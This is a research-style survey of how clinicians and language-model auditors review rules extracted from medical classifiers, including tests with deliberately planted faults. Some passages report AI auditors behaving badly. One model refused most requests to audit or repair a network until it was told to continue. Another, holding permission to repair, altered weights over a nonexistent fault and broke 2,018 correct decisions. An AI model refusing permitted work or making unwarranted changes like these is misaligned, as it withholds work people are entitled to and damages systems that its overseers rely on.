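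The coma score measures how well a patient responds, and a low score normally means that the patient is gravely ill. Staff cannot assess a patient who has a breathing tube, but the database gave all such patients the lowest score. Among patients with low scores, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. The database's curators confirmed the miscoding. Over ten thousand papers had already cited the database, and Gennatas and colleagues write that the literature had largely ignored the problem. The miscoding may also explain the three other rules about low coma scores.

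The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air supplied, so a high ratio is a good sign. But 54% of patients had no recorded ratio, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The disputed rules had cut-offs just above that number, at about 337 and 342. Only patients whose ratio had been measured could therefore exceed the cut-offs, and staff mostly measured it for patients with breathing tubes. Among patients above the lower cut-off, 13% of those with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The clinicians had judged the ratio by its physiology, but in the model it served as a sign of a breathing tube that nobody had recorded.

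A specialist who saw only a list of the model's most important inputs would have missed this. The oxygen ratio was the most important input for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings, so the specialist would have had no reason to object.

The researchers judge that the clinicians were wrong about six of the 12 rules and that faults in the data explain only three. These counts are uncertain. For example, the researchers conclude that the clinicians overestimated the risk of old age, because the records suggest that patients over 80 are in no special danger if their other readings are good. However, doctors may admit very old patients to intensive care only if they are likely to recover, in which case the age pattern resembles the asthma rule and the clinicians were right to distrust it. Someone has to investigate each disputed rule to find out which side is wrong. For the coma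 scores, that meant writing to the database's curators and using a later release to reconstruct which patients had had tubes.

Dropping disputed rules did not improve predictions for held-out patients from the same database, but it did improve them on a later release, in which the curators had re-extracted the same patients' values, and on new patients from the following four years. On the later release, models without the more disputed rules also reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, while models with every rule needed about 800. But performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, so some rules that the clinicians disputed were evidently useful.

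### Twenty-five clinicians and 46 rules

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. The model predicts whether doctors will take out a child's breathing tube 12 hours later and the child will then manage without it for at least 48 hours. This is also an outcome label. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules. Their average ratings followed the actual success rates fairly closely, with an R² of 0.66.

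The researchers scored each disagreement between the data and the clinicians by dividing the difference in ranks by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so a disagreement scores higher when the clinicians agree with one another. One rule ranked 22nd in the data and 13th among the clinicians, a gap of nine places, but it scored 31 because the ratings were nearly unanimous (a standard deviation of 0.29). Another had a gap of 22 places but scored 21 because the clinicians were divided (1.06).

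Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.814 in the unit that had supplied the training data and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 in a second unit. Digitale and colleagues consider a gain of this size unlikely to matter clinically, and it was the best result from seven versions of the reviewed model. They reported all seven because they had no third set of patients on which to choose one. Three of the seven were clearly better than the original model in the second unit.

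The most disputed rule covered children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of these cases ended in successful removal of the ventilator 12 hours later, so the rule ranked lowest of the 46. The clinicians ranked it 43rd from the bottom, among the most promising. They were right to doubt the 0% success rate in the training data, since the rate was 20% in the first unit's test data and 40% in the second unit.

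The clinicians may have been right for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect that they misread "12 hours". A child whom doctors consider ready to breathe alone after 12 hours probably has healthy lungs, but the summary meant only that the child was on a ventilator at that point, and most such children were not ready. The label is also confusing because it counts every case in which nobody tried to remove the tube as "not successful". The model therefore mostly predicts when doctors choose to try, and clinicians asked about the chance of success may well have been answering a different question.

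Ordinary testing would have exposed this rule without asking clinicians, because its success rate was 20% on the held-out patients and zero in the training data.

### From 3,198 rules to 180

*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in accuracy after an expert review. Its system watches the heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation of intensive-care patients and warns of a collapse within the next three hours. The labels depend partly on expert judgment. A measurement, such as oxygen saturation below 90% for more than a minute, first flagged each possible event. Two clinicians then judged whether it called for treatment, and a third settled disagreements. More than a fifth of the events had no recorded treatment and counted only because the clinicians thought someone should have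 intervened.

Wang and colleagues extracted rules from a random forest, used the LASSO to select some of them and gave those to experts. They measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of events that the system caught and the share of alerts that were correct.

| Stage | Rules | F1 on test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the forest | 3,198 | 0.48 |
| After the LASSO | 389 | 0.52 |
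| After expert review and retraining | 180 | 0.56 |

The last four points may not be due to the clinicians alone, because several things changed at once. Three experts scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit), and the researchers averaged the scores. They dropped a rule only if all three experts gave it a 1 and its accuracy was in the bottom third. That test can remove at most about 130 of the 389 rules, which leaves at least 259. The researchers also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may account for some of the 79 or more other rules they removed.

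A panel of 15 experts then reviewed the 180 remaining rules. For each rule, they saw every training case that had triggered it, with the three hours of measurements before the alert. They could change or add conditions, and they settled conflicts by majority vote. Afterward, a program searched for the best thresholds for the rewritten rules. This search might improve any set of rules, so isolating the experts' contribution would require tuning the 389 unreviewed rules in the same way, and the researchers report no such comparison.

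The finished system had an F1 of 0.53 on American patients, compared with 0.46 for the forest at its default threshold and 0.48 at the threshold that maximised F1. More than 70% of the system's alerts were correct, but it caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events. Its median warning time was 20 minutes before the event, compared with 40 for the forest at the F1-maximising threshold, which also caught slightly more events. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules were conservative. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes a similar trade-off on a much smaller scale. Medical experts proposed changes to learned rules, and the one change the researchers could test, an added condition, made a larger share of the rule's alerts correct but caused it to miss more cases.

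### Rules that experts find hard to accept

Reviewers' approval is useful only if they tend to accept sound rules and reject faulty ones. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rules that seem to count evidence toward the wrong diagnosis. They trained a rule-induction program on diagnoses of early dementia, with patients' answers to standard memory questions as inputs. One of the resulting rules classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street, although neurologists would not count the last two as signs of health.

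The lists of rules had an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 pointed the wrong way. As in a decision tree, the later conditions are based on few patients and may be coincidences. When several conditions fit about equally well, the program also does not favor the sensible one.

Pazzani and colleagues then told the program in which direction each input could count as evidence. Accuracy was 90.7% with this restriction and 90.6% without it, so the strange conditions had not improved accuracy. The researchers also tried reversing every direction, so that greater age, for example, could count only as evidence against dementia. Accuracy fell to 88.1%, which was still higher than the 86.7% that C4.5's decision trees reached on the same data. An auditor who looked only at accuracy could therefore have chosen the reversed rules over the decision trees.

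In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), experts rated how willing they would be to use rules with and without strange conditions, for dementia and for the risk of intellectual disability. On average they preferred the rules without the strange conditions, which were at least as accurate. Experts' preferences will match the quality of the rules in this way whenever current medical knowledge is right about the direction of an effect, but a reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar will also reject real discoveries. The clinicians who underrated high urea and bilirubin might have rejected four good rules.

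### What makes a rule convincing

People also respond to features of a rule that have little to do with whether it is true. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people recruited online. The participants were not experts, so the researchers chose subjects that called for common sense, such as which mushrooms are poisonous and which cities are pleasant to live in. In most experiments, participants compared a short rule with a long one that covered a similar number of cases, and chose the one they found more plausible.

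Participants preferred the longer rule for mushrooms and for cities, and had no clear preference for films or traffic accidents, although rule designers usually assume that people prefer short rules. The word "and" may partly explain the preference for longer rules. In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, while in a rule every condition must hold at once. When the researchers admitted only people who had passed a test on this point, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. In the mushroom task, 44% of would-be participants failed the screening quiz, compared with 13% before the researchers added the questions about "and".

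Doctors may share the taste for longer rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 finding by Kononenko that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because the rules were too short. The doctors preferred explanations that listed the evidence for and against a diagnosis from every input. That preference may be reasonable, since a doctor would want to know that the other findings fit too, but it favours rules with superfluous conditions, such as the weekend condition a program might add to explain a few mislabelled patients.

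In one experiment, participants saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Across all pairs of rules, a higher percentage made a rule more plausible to participants, but a larger number of films had no detectable effect. In one pair, the first rule covered 995 films and was right for 52% of them, while the second covered 55 films and was right for 53%. The first estimate is much more trustworthy, and the difference between the percentages is negligible. A reviewer who judged rules this way would overrate a rule that was right for all eight patients it covered.

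A rule's plausibility also generally rose with the relevance of its most relevant condition, even if the others were weak. In the triage example, "oxygen below 92%" might make a rule seem more plausible regardless of its other conditions.

These participants knew little about the subjects, whereas specialists judging rules in their own field can check such impressions against their knowledge. It is unclear how much this protects them, because Fürnkranz and colleagues did not test specialists. The clinicians in the two hospital studies that used blind ratings had a useful safeguard, because they judged the risk of a group of patients rather than whether a rule sounded right.

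### Whether readable models help people notice mistakes

Someone who uses a model every day sees its faults in individual predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments in which several thousand people saw a model's predictions for apartments and then made their own. Only some could see how the model worked. The model made a large mistake on each of a few unusual apartments.

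People who could see the model's workings were less likely to correct these mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, meaning that the details on the screen distracted people from what was odd about the apartment. When they went back to their first two experiments, they found that people with the most information, a fully visible model with eight inputs, made the largest errors both in guessing what the model would predict and in their own predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

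Reading rules may still be useful in an audit, because an auditor has time, looks for faults on purpose and can try invented cases, while the participants in the experiments had to make a prediction. But the experiments undermine a common argument for printing rules beside each prediction, that the doctor on duty will then catch the errors. A nurse who sees "can wait" next to a tidy list of conditions may look less carefully at the patient.

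### Faults that more data would not reveal

Defenders of expert review can reply that small gains in accuracy don't capture its value, because reviewers catch faults that no test set would reveal. The asthma rule supports them. Held-out patients from the same hospitals had received the same treatment, so the rule would have passed any test on their records. It would probably have held at other hospitals too, because doctors everywhere regard asthma as dangerous in pneumonia patients. More data would only have increased the researchers' confidence that asthmatics could be sent home.

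The miscoded coma scores are a similar case when the test data come from the same database. Gennatas and colleagues note that if an analyst tunes the penalty's strength on held-out patients from that database, the best choice is to ignore the clinicians altogether. Tests on differently coded records can reveal the problem, but only if the analyst has such records and knows that they differ.

The reply is much weaker for rules that reflect coincidences in the data. The rule with no successes among children on ventilators was probably one of these, and checking it on held-out patients was enough to reveal the problem. It makes sense to run that check first, since it takes almost no effort, and have clinicians review only the rules that pass.

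These studies could not measure how reliably reviewers catch the remaining faults. The researchers did not know beforehand which rules were faulty, so they could count the problems that the clinicians found but not the ones they missed. Agreement between clinicians and data is also weak evidence that a rule is sound, because both may reflect the same mistaken practice. The strongest evidence for review is therefore a handful of serious faults that nobody was looking for but that people found by reading the rules.

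### How many rules a reviewer can handle

Clinicians took 41 minutes on average to rate 126 rules from the Boston intensive-care data, or about 20 seconds per rule. In the study of children on ventilators, the median was 19.9 minutes for 46 rules, or 26 seconds per rule. One person can therefore quickly rate about 50 to 130 rules in a session, if each rule has only a few conditions. That is far less work than judging 24,508 patients one by one. It is unknown whether the last ratings in a session are as careful as the first.

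Rating larger sets soon becomes impractical. Gennatas and colleagues would have liked clinicians to rate all 2,000 of RuleFit's candidate rules, which would take each clinician almost 11 hours at the same speed. The 3,198 rules from Wang and colleagues' forest would take more than 17 hours at that speed, and probably longer in practice because even their final rules averaged 8.9 conditions. Their 15 experts worked through a grid of 180 rules by 40 inputs, or 7,200 cells.

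A quick rating also only identifies disputes, and finding out who is right takes much longer. The two studies that used blind ratings each examined only about a dozen disputed rules closely. An auditor with a few hundred rules could have several specialists rate different parts of the list, with some overlap to measure how much they agree, and then investigate the dozen largest disputes.

For everyday use, Wang and colleagues grouped their 180 rules under nine descriptions, few enough to memorize, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure. The descriptions leave out the rules' thresholds, so a doctor who suspects that a badly chosen threshold caused an alert has to open a separate panel and read the full rule.

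## Do audits find faults known to be in the model?

To count the faults that auditors miss, researchers need a full list of what is wrong with a model. They can get one by adding the faults themselves. They put a known error in some copies of the model, leave the others unchanged, and give them all to an auditor who does not know which copies have the error.

An audit's quality depends on both the share of faults it finds and the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Suppose the imaginary hospital makes ten copies of its triage network and alters five so that they classify patients over 80 with a fast pulse as able to wait. If a nurse objects to four of the altered copies and one of the others, she has found 80% of the planted faults and raised false alarms on 20% of the unaltered copies. If she objects to all ten, she has found every fault, but her objections don't help the hospital tell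 the altered copies from the unaltered ones.

Asking people how clear or trustworthy they find a model's rules does not show whether they can find its faults. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, an explanation tool, and questions designed to bring out six common problems. To create one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems, even though expressing confusion counted as spotting one. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

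Medical studies show a similar gap between opinion and performance. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals generally welcomed explanations as a safety measure, but the explanations did little to help them understand the model's limitations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed research on explanations for clinicians and rated only eight studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians reported high trust in the explanations, but this does not show whether they would have noticed a faulty model.

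### Early tests with planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in classifiers to test heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that a classifier supposedly relied on. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The heat maps highlighted the backgrounds. But when 54 people used heat maps to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were fit for sale, some still recommended one with this kind of fault.

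Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, and the heat maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels. Participants firmly rejected a classifier with this fault, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment with 200 people, only some of whom were told what kind of irrelevant signal the classifier might be using. Participants who were not told did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers with any of the three explanation methods. Those who were told did so with only one method, which requires the user to name the suspected signal in advance. An auditor who receives an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know which signal to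 suspect. Heat maps also tended to highlight an irrelevant tag on an image even when the network did not use it.

People do somewhat better when they can choose from a list. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes an earlier test in which online workers picked the planted fault from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. However, the workers knew that there was a fault, and the options included the right answer.

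### Twenty-four faults in stroke models

The most detailed tests on clinical classifiers used language models as auditors. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) had shown that language models can describe and debug generalised additive models, which make predictions by adding up readable curves. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) set a harder task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not see inside the models, so it had to work out what they did by submitting invented patients and examining the predictions.

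Liu and Yang used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained models on 25 facts recorded when each patient entered the trial. All the labels were outcomes, which were death within six months for half the models and death or dependency at six months for the rest. They trained four kinds of model on each outcome, which gave eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each, with one fault per copy, for 32 models in total.

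They planted each fault by adding a term to the model's score:

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

The score $f(x)$ is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of the outcome to the chance of avoiding it. Lowering it by 1.0 turns a 50% risk into about 27%. To reverse a risk factor, the researchers add $\delta(x) = -2(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$ to the score, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the factor at its reference value. If drowsiness adds 0.8 to a patient's score, this subtracts 1.6, so the drowsy patient scores 0.8 lower than the same patient would if alert.

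Astra audited each model three times, in separate sessions of about 16 minutes. Its instructions were to describe the model and list its problems, with no mention of planted faults. Liu and Yang fixed the criteria for a correct answer before the first run, and a program applied them. For example, of all the patients in the reported group or the planted one, at least half had to be in both.

| Planted fault | Change to the score | Runs that found it | Models on which a script found it |
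|---|---|---|---|
| Group with too low a risk | −1.0 for 6% to 13% of patients | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | The factor's effect becomes its negative | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut-off | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively based on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The one fault it missed was the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression where difficulty with perceiving space had raised the score by only 0.29 on average before the reversal. The other reversed factors had effects of 0.44 to 1.75. The study did not include smaller faults, which might well be harder to find.

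The script in the last column is a short program Liu and Yang wrote for comparison. It searches groups defined by one to three conditions, looks for large steps, and checks whether established risk factors change the prediction in the right direction. It found all 24 faults. Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of fault to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of the established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so the study does not show how Astra would do with a kind that nobody had described.

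A program and a language model may also miss different faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this on the recorded actions of AI agents doing clinical tasks, not on classifiers. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

### Faithful descriptions of 128 terms

Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, terms whose slope changes at chosen cut-offs, and products of two inputs. These surrogates fit the models' scores slightly better than those an analyst fitted by a standard method (mean R² of 0.976 against 0.959), but they were about three times as long (median of 128 terms against 42). That is too many terms to check quickly against medical knowledge, and Liu and Yang call such a surrogate a description that can be tested, rather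 than one that a clinician reads.

The analyst's surrogates also show that a high score can be misleading. They had no terms for the groups of patients in whom the researchers had planted a fault, so they could not describe those faults properly. Yet their R² was at least 0.968 for all eight logistic regressions, including two with a fault of this kind. A specialist who saw only the surrogate and its R² would have had little reason to suspect an omission.

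### Long lists of problems

Finding a fault is less useful if the auditor buries it among false ones. Astra reported 1,132 problems over its 96 runs, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the audited model. They had expected at most 10% to fail this check. In fact 60% did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but smaller than the check required | 412 | 38% |
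| Present for some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The check required an average effect of at least 0.25, and most of the failures were real steps too small to pass. The researchers sorted the failures after seeing the results, and the exact shares depend on the cut-offs they chose then. Still, 15% is a fairer estimate than 60% of how often Astra described something that was not there.

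The number of problems Astra listed depended heavily on the kind of model. It averaged 1.5 per run for logistic regressions and 19 for boosted trees, whose predictions move in steps by design. Astra also listed more problems for clean models (17.3 per run) than for faulty ones (10.0), and only three of the 24 runs on clean models ended with no problems listed.

Suppose a hospital group has 100 such models, ten of which have a fault like the planted ones. If the group investigated every model for which Astra listed a problem, it would find nearly all ten, but at these rates it would also investigate about 79 of the 90 others. When Astra found the planted fault, it listed it first in 68 of 69 runs. On clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only six of 24 runs. If the group used a program to check the first problem on each list and investigated only the models where it passed,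 it would still catch nine of the ten faults, and would investigate only about 23 of the other models. Some of those might have real irregularities, since "clean" means only that nobody had planted a fault.

Astra's lists of surprising medical relationships were less reliable still. From the clean models, it extracted 601 relationships that were not already established, such as two findings that together raised the risk more than expected. Liu and Yang tested each on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. An ordinary statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list of 101, of which 28% held. After the researchers removed every relationship that failed a test on the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33% and 30%. An accurate description of a model will include any patterns the model learned from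 noise in its training data.

### Labels that followed an outdated rule

Liu and Yang added their faults to finished stroke models. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, put theirs into the training data instead, which is closer to what happens when experts supply faulty labels. Their small networks screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. A written protocol sends a request to a physicist if any of four rules applies:

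- The dose requested for the tumour exceeds the maximum allowed there.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the treated area for the plan to spare it.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy permits.
- The request names a structure that is missing from the patient's scans.

All other requests go to automated planning. A program produced the labels by applying the protocol to invented requests. They are therefore neither expert labels nor outcome labels, though they resemble the labels of an expert who never makes a mistake in applying the protocol.

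For three of the networks, that expert was in effect working from an old version of the protocol. In their training data, a request was labeled for the physicist only when the cord limit was more than 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) below what the anatomy permitted, so these networks learned to pass requests that were 1 or 2 gray short. In twelve others, one of the four rules never applied on its own during training. If every request that broke the jawbone rule also broke the maximum-dose rule, for example, a network could classify all of them correctly without learning the jawbone rule, just as the triage network could ignore chest pain when every patient with chest pain had an ECG.

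The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, received the protocol and the network's 433 weights and unit thresholds, but could not run code or query the network. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks (95% confidence interval 67% to 97%). These were all twelve that ignored a rule, all three with the outdated threshold, and only one of the three with a hidden trigger.

The outdated threshold was visible in the weights of single units. In simplified form, a unit that compares the two cord doses switches on when the shortfall in gray exceeds

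$$-\frac{10\,b}{w},$$

where $w$ is its weight on the dose that the anatomy requires and $b$ is a constant. With $w = 2$ and $b = -0.52$, it switches on at 2.6 gray. In the three faulty networks the earliest such unit switched on between 2.5 and 2.7 gray, while in the others it did so at almost zero. Opus 5.5 worked out these points by itself. It had not simply guessed from the protocol, because when the researchers withheld the weights it suspected the jawbone rule every time and predicted the wrong kind of error.

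However, a simple calculation could do the same job. Networks that ignored a rule had weak weights on that rule's inputs, and choosing the rule with the weakest weights correctly identified the ignored rule in all twelve. The researchers chose this calculation, and a similar one for the threshold, after they knew the faults.

Opus 5.5 also had to describe each fault as a condition on the inputs, such as a cord limit up to 3 gray below what the anatomy permits. A physicist can read and dispute such a description far more easily than a formula of 128 terms. It can be short because it covers only where the network departs from the protocol. The stroke models had no protocol, so Astra had to describe each model in full.

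### Clearing a healthy network

An auditor must also be able to tell when nothing is wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Opus 5.5 five healthy networks, each with at most seven errors in more than 400,000 test requests. It cleared two without being pressed for an answer. It cleared a third, tentatively, only after the researchers cut off its reasoning and demanded an answer. It reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth, also when pressed for an answer, and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

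The audit conditions were partly to blame for the false alarm. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of the 23 audits of networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold. The false alarm could still have done harm, because Opus 5.5 had permission to repair what it found, and its change of two weights made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. All 16 of its repairs to real faults removed the fault, and 14 of them made no correct decision wrong.

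There is a basic reason why clearing a model is harder than faulting it. One wrong answer proves that a fault exists, but a clean bill of health has to cover every possible case. If an auditor tests $n$ randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the true error rate $p$ could still be as high as the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,$$

which is about $3/n$. After 150 faultless tests, the network could still be wrong on 2% of cases. A fault that affects six patients in 1,000 would escape 150 random tests about 41% of the time.

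When a protocol exists as a program, an auditor can run far more tests than that. Nusrat and Nusrat compared each of the 21 networks in their main experiment with the protocol on 399,528 requests, which took 0.4 seconds for all of them together. Every faulty network made at least 354 errors, and no healthy one made more than three. This test therefore caught every planted fault and cleared every healthy network, which the language model could not do. (A formal proof would cover all possible requests, and should be feasible for networks this small, but the researchers did not attempt one.)

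### Audits without a protocol

People usually train classifiers on experts' judgements because nobody has managed to write down the experts' rules, so there is no program to test the classifiers against. An auditor could ask experts to label new cases, but inconsistencies in their labels would hide small faults. If nurses' labels are wrong at random 10% of the time, even a perfect triage network will disagree with them on about 100 of 1,000 patients, give or take ten. A fault that affects six patients would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

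Without a protocol, it may also be unclear what counts as a fault. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang had already tested Astra on networks that predicted death after a brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. They trained one of these networks on outcome labels that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, to imitate a region where families take dying patients home. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra refused 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network. In some refusals, it argued that nobody can call a group's risk distorted without saying what the risk should be. Liu and Yang accept that this argument is mathematically correct. When they added a paragraph telling Astra to choose a sensible standard itself and continue, the refusals stopped.

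Astra identified the women farmers in all six runs when it had a tool for calculations, and it did equally well with and without access to the weights. It looked for groups whose predicted risk differed from that of a simpler model, which added up the effects of each input. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network trained on correct labels. A script again found the group too, but it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

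An audit of this kind could draw attention to a bias that all the experts share, but it could not show that their judgment was wrong. For example, the nurses believe that a fast pulse in a young woman is usually anxiety, so the network would rate young women with a fast pulse as less urgent than their other readings imply, and the audit could flag them. But these women could really have a lower risk than the sum of their characteristics suggests, and only evidence from outside the labels could settle the question. If the nurses had instead underestimated every patient's urgency by the same amount, no group would stand out and the audit would find nothing.

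Tests with planted faults also measure only whether an auditor can find faults that somebody thought to plant. Nusrat and Nusrat's four trial networks also had an unintended fault. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5 found the planted fault in all four networks but did not report the unintended one in any of them.

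### The missing test with specialists

None of the three studies that used Astra or Opus 5.5 as the auditor tested human auditors, so they don't show how many of the 24 stroke faults a stroke physician would have found, or how many clean models the physician would have wrongly reported as faulty. The participants in the earlier experiments were mostly data scientists, online workers and people with some experience of machine learning.

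The closest test of this is a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers deliberately trained some models to be biased, for instance to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Clinicians diagnosed patients with about 73% accuracy without a model's help. Help from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heat map, while help from a biased model lowered it by 11.3. Heat maps showing that a biased model used irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

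The clinicians were diagnosing patients from descriptions of real cases, not auditing a model, and each saw only a few cases from a biased model. They also had no rules to read. Most of them would probably have been suspicious of a written rule such as "If the patient is 80 or older, then pneumonia."

Liu and Yang have published their 32 models and the key to the planted faults, so other researchers could extract rules from each model and give them to stroke specialists. Such a test would have to distinguish faults that the rules omit from faults that the specialists miss. In one set of boosted trees, the planted fault reversed the effect of unconsciousness, which changed the predictions for only 1% of patients. A short list of rules could easily omit that effect, and then even an excellent reviewer would approve the list.

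## Can rules be extracted from classifiers of images and text?

Rules about triage patients are readable because the inputs have names. A nurse knows what oxygen saturation is, so she can dispute "oxygen saturation below 92%". A colour photograph of a mole, however, enters a classifier as 150,528 numbers if it measures 224 by 224 pixels. A dermatologist can't judge a rule such as "if the red value of pixel 31,407 is above 0.43, then melanoma", or a rule about one of the numbers inside the network.

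A readable rule about an image or a text has to refer to something a person recognises, such as a region of the picture, a named feature like "irregular border", or a phrase. A program, usually another neural network, must then detect whether that feature is present. The auditor therefore has to check both that the rule matches the classifier and that the detector for "irregular border" responds to irregular borders. If the detector responds instead to hairs lying across the mole, the rule can still have perfect fidelity, but a dermatologist who approves it will be approving a criterion the classifier does not use.

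### Rules over image patches

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, adapted FidexGlo, the program that merges rules written for single cases, to images. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, their method works as follows:

1. Cut every image into overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, which gives 484 patches.
2. Train a small network to guess the digit from one patch and its position.
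3. For each patch, record the probability that the small network gives to each of the ten digits. Together with the original pixels, this makes 5,624 numbers per image.
4. Train a larger network on these numbers, with the rounding first layer that FidexGlo requires.
5. Run FidexGlo on the larger network.

One of the resulting rules for the digit nine requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a nine and one patch at the bottom not to look like part of an eight. Without the last condition, an eight could satisfy the rule. A rule for zero, with three patches and one pixel, covers 3,362 training images and agrees with the network's prediction on all of them. People can follow such rules when they see the patches drawn on the image.

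Boutay and colleagues also tried the method on small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and on faces labelled happy or not happy. Labelling these images did not require a specialist.

| Images | Rules | Conditions per rule | Training images per rule | Fidelity | Test images no rule covers | Fidelity where a rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,825 | 3.2 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
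| Animals and vehicles | 22,233 | 4.0 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |
| Faces | 7,277 | 3.8 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 89.9% |

The published fidelity counts an image that no rule covers as an agreement. Leaving those images out, as in the last column, lowers fidelity for animals and vehicles from 76.6% to 69.0%. The digits are centred and similar in size, but a cat can appear at any angle and distance, so the program needed 22,233 rules for 50,000 training photographs, which is too many rules for any specialist to review.

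The conditions also become harder to interpret. One rule for trucks uses the probability that a patch is part of a frog, probably because of the brown and grey colours at the front of the truck. The small network identifies the correct object from a single patch only a third of the time, so "looks like a frog" means some undefined mixture of colours.

The special design lowers accuracy only slightly, to 92.7% on the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary network of the same type. As with tabular data, however, the method cannot explain an ordinary network that is already trained. Heat maps don't need the patch conditions, but they give less information. *Fidex and FidexGlo* points out that a heat map will highlight the mole whether the answer is melanoma or not.

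### Rules over named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, like the one that identified birds by features such as "grey back", translates its input into named features as part of classification. If it combines those features in a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, the rules can be read directly from the tree.

However, somebody has to label the training images for every feature, and few projects can pay specialists to do it. Many developers now use labels from vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors trained on such labels recognise the features they are named after. One task was to classify artificial pictures by whether they contained a red pill. A model trained on machine-made feature labels had an F1 score of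 0.96 on this task. Its average score for recognising the features themselves was 0.31, while a model trained on the correct feature labels scored 0.99. The first model was therefore nearly always right about the pill, although most of its named features did not correspond to their names.

Machine-made labels are sometimes better than this. For features of birds, such as bill shape, the best vision-language model had 97% precision and 90% recall against the human labels. But an auditor can't tell from accuracy on the final task whether the labels are good or poor, so the auditor has to test each detector on images that people have labelled for that feature.

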